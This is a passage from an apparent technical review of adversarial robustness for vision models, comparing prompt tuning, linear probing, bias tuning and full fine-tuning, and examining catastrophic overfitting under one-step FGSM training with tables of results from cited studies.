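With more classes to learn from, the same kind of prompt can improve robustness on other datasets. When Chen and colleagues trained APT on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on ten other datasets, average robust accuracy rose from 10.9% to 11.7%. ADAPT scored almost the same as APT. Li and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 10.4% to 12.1%, after training a single vector on 100 images per class. Training very few parameters therefore does not by itself prevent overfitting when there are few images and those parameters can fit cues specific to the images' classes.

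### Training the whole encoder

None of these base-to-new experiments includes full-parameter adversarial training on the base classes, so they can't show whether freezing the encoders makes the failure better or worse. TeCoA did update the whole image encoder, but it did so on ImageNet, and Chen and colleagues use it without further training.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest comparison. It trained both kinds of method on ImageNet and tested them on other datasets with perturbations limited to 1/255. On six of those datasets (Caltech101, SUN397, and sets of pets, flowers, aircraft and cars), the prompt-tuning method FAP averaged 54.3% clean and 28.6% robust accuracy. PMG-AFT, which fine-tunes the image encoder while keeping it close to the original CLIP, averaged 41.2% and 27.0%.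 Prompt tuning thus kept far more clean accuracy with similar robustness.

However, the full-parameter baselines may be weak. TeCoA has 34.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet in this comparison, but Chen and colleagues report 40.1% for a TeCoA encoder at a limit four times as large, even though a larger limit should reduce clean accuracy more.

Updating CLIP's own weights can also damage its performance on other data. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes distilling robustness from another CLIP model into a ViT-B/32 model whose weights were not frozen. Clean accuracy on Food101, which was not part of the training data, fell from 75% to 61%. They attribute the drop to overfitting on the fine-tuning dataset, so poor transfer is not limited to prompt tuning.

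## Robust pretrained models: training the last layer, and one-step attacks

Adversarial prompt tuning works only if the frozen image encoder is already robust. The same is true of linear probing, which freezes a pretrained network and trains only a new final classifier. Linear probing is a form of transfer learning that takes little compute and adapts a network trained on one task, often ImageNet, to another. When the network is robust and the new task resembles the old one, linear probing can beat full-parameter adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, its robust accuracy is more than 20 points lower than with full-parameter adversarial training.

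Linear probing also stayed stable with a one-step training attack at limits where full-parameter training collapsed. Freezing the early layers is a plausible reason, but nobody has tested it separately.

### Reusing robust features

Let $z(x)$ be the list of features that the frozen network passes to its last layer. Adversarial linear probing trains only the classifier's weights $W$:

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(W z(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

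ViT-B has 768 features, so a ten-class linear classifier has 7,690 parameters including biases, about 0.01% of the network. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero gives ordinary linear probing on clean images.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, used the ordinary version to see how much robustness a new classifier inherits. They first reset the last blocks of adversarially trained Wide ResNets and retrained them on clean images from the same dataset. Accuracy under PGD-20 held up when they retrained only the last few of 17 blocks, then dropped suddenly as they retrained more. They then froze everything except the classifier and moved to a new dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-20 accuracy:

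| Transfer | Limit | Standard start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% / 0.00% | 72.05% / 17.70% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% / 0.01% | 88.33% / 22.66% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% / 0.05% | 68.88% / 15.21% |

The new classifiers were partly robust without any adversarial training on the new task. But transfer from ImageNet achieved only about half the robustness of networks trained adversarially from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which reached 53.1% and 29.5% robust accuracy at the same 5/255 limit. With very few training images per class, however, transfer beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy.

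The features also didn't have to be completely frozen. Shafahi and colleagues trained the classifier first and then all the weights, with a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust network. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, this gave 79.4% clean and 17.6% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with the frozen network, and robustness was almost the same. When they used the penalty to retrain a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images, clean accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.7% and robust accuracy from 22.8% to 23.4%. RiFT gained about as much on CIFAR-100, so training only a single layer, as it does, may not be essential.

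Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared partial and full fine-tuning when both are adversarial. They pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images without class labels, using three kinds of puzzle and perturbed inputs. They then added a randomly initialised last block and classifier, and trained on the labels with the first three blocks either frozen or trainable. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-20 accuracy:

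| Pretraining puzzle | First three blocks frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| find the missing patch | 74.30% / 37.65% | 86.02% / 51.05% |
| identify the rotation | 82.32% / 45.10% | 85.66% / 50.40% |
| order the shuffled patches | 72.76% / 32.59% | 84.50% / 49.61% |

Freezing lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 12 points and robust accuracy by 5 to 17 points. All three partly frozen networks also did worse than one trained adversarially from scratch (84.7% clean and 47.2% robust accuracy). The last block of a standard ResNet-50 holds over 60% of the weights, so the parameter budget was not especially small. The more likely problem is that the frozen blocks had learned features for solving puzzles that were not good enough for recognising objects.

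### When the last layer is enough

The features fit better when the robust network has learned to classify ImageNet. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned such a Swin-B adversarially on five datasets, including CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). In the last column, they trained the classifier by adversarial linear probing first and then trained all the weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255:

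| Dataset | Linear probing | Full-parameter, random classifier | Full-parameter, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16% / 37.30% | 93.02% / 59.12% | 94.18% / 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65% / 25.46% | 74.36% / 35.62% | 76.25% / 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 81.79% / 54.47% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 83.78% / 55.42% |
| CUB-200 | 69.88% / 24.56% | 70.83% / 31.55% | 74.28% / 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55% / 45.45% | 65.85% / 24.79% | 91.55% / 45.57% |

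Linear probing beat the usual kind of full-parameter training on Caltech256 and, by more than 20 points, on Stanford Dogs. Stanford Dogs is an unusually favourable case because its images come from ImageNet, so the frozen network had already learned to tell the breeds apart.

In the last column, full-parameter training starts with a trained classifier, and it matches or beats linear probing on every dataset. A random classifier probably sends misleading gradients into the robust layers early in training and damages them. Freezing those layers prevents the damage, but so does training the classifier first. On Dogs, the last column matches linear probing exactly in clean accuracy and in AutoAttack accuracy at both limits tested. Early stopping probably kept a checkpoint that had hardly moved from the linear probe, so training the other layers added almost nothing.

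Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned on clean images to see how much robustness came from pretraining. On Caltech256, adversarial fine-tuning accounted for 13% of the linear probe's final robust accuracy and 99% of the fully fine-tuned network's. A linear probe therefore depends on the robustness its frozen layers already have. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the perturbation limit used in pretraining, linear probing on Dogs reached 73.5%, against 67.3% for training only the biases and the classifier. At 8/255, bias tuning did better, with 35.9% against 30.9% for linear probing. With standard pretraining, adversarial linear probing stayed below 5% under PGD on both datasets tested.

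Comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean images takes relatively little compute and can indicate whether adversarial linear probing will work. Across 51 models, the better linear probing did in this comparison, the better its adversarial version did relative to full-parameter adversarial training (a correlation of 0.90).

### FGSM and catastrophic overfitting

Like other kinds of freezing, linear probing saves little time when the attack has many steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks in one full-sized step:

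$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

FGSM works if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the original image, 3.0 after a change of 4/255 and 0.1 after a change of 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, where the loss is only 0.1, while PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak. Training on FGSM images can therefore produce a network whose loss is low at the end of the step but high along the way.

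Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden shift to this kind of network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The network ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks a collapse at 8/255 in more detail. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Monitoring only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would not reveal the collapse.

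### One-step training from a robust start

In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) tested whether FGSM also collapses when training starts from a robust network. They took Swin-B and ViT-B models adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, Stanford Dogs and Flowers102. They compared FGSM with seven-step PGD for full-parameter training, linear probing, bias tuning and adapters (small trainable modules added to the network). All the restricted methods also trained the classifier.

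None of the FGSM runs collapsed at 4/255 or 8/255. With Swin-B, FGSM training averaged 0.4 points less robust accuracy than PGD training at 4/255 and 1.4 points less at 8/255, but slightly higher clean accuracy at both. AutoAttack gave similar results on 1,000 test images each from Dogs and Flowers102, with average differences between FGSM and PGD training of 0.5 and 0.4 points at 8/255. The robustness was therefore not an artefact of a weak test.

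The methods' results differed more at larger limits. The next table gives the robust accuracy of Swin-B on Caltech256 under ten-step PGD. Each cell lists accuracy after PGD training, then after FGSM training, with both training attacks using the limit shown.

| Limit | Full-parameter | Adapters | Bias tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.42% / 50.13% | 57.78% / 56.86% | 57.42% / 55.50% | 53.43% / 52.30% |
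| 12/255 | 40.90% / 37.67% | 46.06% / 41.54% | 44.97% / 39.43% | – |
| 16/255 | 34.45% / 24.45% | 37.14% / 26.87% | 35.36% / 24.14% | 31.07% / 27.23% |
| 24/255 | 2.94% / 9.10% | 25.73% / 5.93% | 23.69% / 9.13% | 17.84% / 11.94% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 10.88% / 5.01% |

With FGSM, full-parameter training began to collapse at a perturbation size of 12/255, adapters at 16/255 and bias tuning at 24/255. Linear probing did not collapse even at 32/255, an eighth of the full brightness range. "Stable" describes only the training curve, though, and a stable run can still have poor robustness. At 32/255, linear probing with FGSM reached 5% robust accuracy, less than half of what it reached with PGD. Bias tuning was stable at 16/255, but its robust accuracy was 11 points lower with FGSM than with PGD, a slightly larger gap than for full-parameter training, which did collapse. These figures come from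 each run's most robust checkpoint, so they do not show how far accuracy fell afterwards.

FGSM fine-tuning took about a quarter as long as PGD fine-tuning. On Caltech256, freezing everything except the classifier saved about 91 minutes with either attack, which was 11% of the 810 minutes that full-parameter PGD training took and 40% of the 231 minutes that full-parameter FGSM training took. Freezing therefore saves a larger share of training time when the attack needs less compute.

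### The accuracy cost of each restriction

These are the FGSM results for Swin-B at 8/255, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Dataset | Full-parameter | Adapters | Bias tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.38% / 57.60% | 94.03% / 56.21% | 91.84% / 52.29% | 87.31% / 32.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.39% / 35.74% | 77.02% / 34.55% | 75.42% / 33.01% | 68.78% / 23.42% |
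| Caltech256 | 77.87% / 50.13% | 86.92% / 56.86% | 84.81% / 55.50% | 86.74% / 52.21% |
| Stanford Dogs | 66.75% / 23.82% | 86.76% / 34.95% | 86.49% / 35.86% | 89.11% / 33.37% |
| Flowers102 | 80.87% / 47.37% | 81.54% / 48.71% | 84.60% / 48.76% | 80.53% / 40.38% |

Linear probing, the most stable method, lowered robust accuracy by 25 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 7 on Flowers102. The drop on CIFAR-10 was almost the same with PGD training, so it came from training only the last layer, not from the one-step attack. Adapters were a better compromise, raising clean accuracy on all five datasets and lowering robust accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

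As in Hua and colleagues' experiments, starting from a random classifier explains much of the poor full-parameter result on Dogs. When Zhao and Bagchi trained the classifier first, full-parameter PGD training improved from 65.3% clean and 24.5% robust accuracy to 86.2% and 36.6%. Bias tuning reached 86.2% and 37.2%, so updating few parameters had almost no advantage left, at least with PGD. Repeating the sweep to 32/255 with a trained classifier would show whether the random classifier also contributed to the collapses.

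### Whether freezing the early layers prevents collapse

Robust overfitting seems to come mostly from the late layers, but Lin and colleagues trace catastrophic overfitting to the early ones. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start and a perturbation size of 16/255, and made small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time to see how much this affected the loss. Before catastrophic overfitting, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. As it began, the early layers became sensitive first, and by the end they were the most distorted. The largest singular values of their filters nearly tripled.

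Lin and colleagues propose that a few large weights in the early layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the one-step attack (FGSM) without making the network robust. To test this, they removed the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points and accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. This supports the idea that the early layers help defeat FGSM, but accuracy under PGD recovered very little, and deleting weights damages a network in other ways too.

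Their remedy, LAP, is better evidence. It perturbs the weights during training, most strongly in the first layer and less with depth. The fifth layer's setting is about a sixth of the first's. At 8/255, adding LAP to plain FGSM raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 41.2%. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent the shortcuts, and perturbing all layers equally substantially lowered clean accuracy.

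Linear probing fits this account because frozen early layers can't become distorted. Bias tuning partly fits it. Bias tuning doesn't change any weight matrix before the classifier, so the singular values of those matrices can't grow, and it tolerated larger limits than full-parameter training. But it still collapsed at 24/255, so collapse doesn't always require those values to grow. Full-parameter training was stable at the usual limit of 8/255, so freezing the early layers isn't necessary at that limit.

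The methods also collapsed in order of the number of parameters they trained, from the whole network down to the classifier. Zhao and Bagchi's more general explanation is that training fewer parameters limits how far the features can change. Li and colleagues' subspace training also prevented catastrophic overfitting, while allowing every layer to change. Freezing only the early half of Swin-B and only the late half, in separate runs at 16/255, would help distinguish the two explanations.

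*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* explains the collapse in a way that does not depend on depth. The paper compares collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. The training loss therefore does little to reverse the drift, and freezing could help by removing most of the directions in which weights can drift. However, the paper's example of such a direction is in the last layer, where larger weights can make predictions so confident that the attack's gradient nearly vanishes. Linear probing trains only that layer and did not collapse, so drift there may be harmless when the features are robust.

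The architecture may also contribute to the stability of full-parameter training. Zhao and Bagchi's comparison from scratch used a ResNet-50, which collapsed at 8/255. Lin and colleagues trained a small vision transformer from scratch with plain FGSM, and it collapsed at 16/255 but not at 8/255 or 12/255. Swin-B was no more stable than that, even with a robust start. However, the small transformer reached only 39% clean accuracy at 8/255, so it may have learned too little to collapse. Training Swin-B with FGSM from standard pretrained weights would show how much the robust start contributes.

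### Ordinary fine-tuning from a standard start

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* reports how the choice of trainable parameters affects robustness without adversarial training. It fine-tunes a standard ViT-B on clean images and repeatedly tests it with PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech256, robust accuracy with several fine-tuning methods rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy kept improving.

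For each method, the paper plots a curve of the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy reached during training. The method's score is the area under this curve, and higher is better. Compacter is a compressed kind of adapter, and (IA)³ learns only to rescale features.

| Method | Trainable fraction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
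| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Bias tuning | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The trade-off was steeper on Caltech256, CUB-200 and Dogs, where robustness dropped sharply as clean accuracy approached its maximum. The paper recommends bias tuning for simple tasks and Compacter, which works inside the attention layers, for these harder ones. But Compacter scored only 0.01 higher than bias tuning on each of the three, so the case for switching is weak. The number of trainable parameters does not explain the ranking, since Compacter and (IA)³ train the same fraction of parameters but score differently on every dataset.

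Linear probing had the lowest score on Dogs, although it did very well on that dataset when the pretrained model was robust. The two experiments differ in their training and attack limits, but the frozen features are the most likely reason for the reversal. In this experiment they came from standard training, and training the classifier on clean images did nothing to keep it from using the most fragile features.
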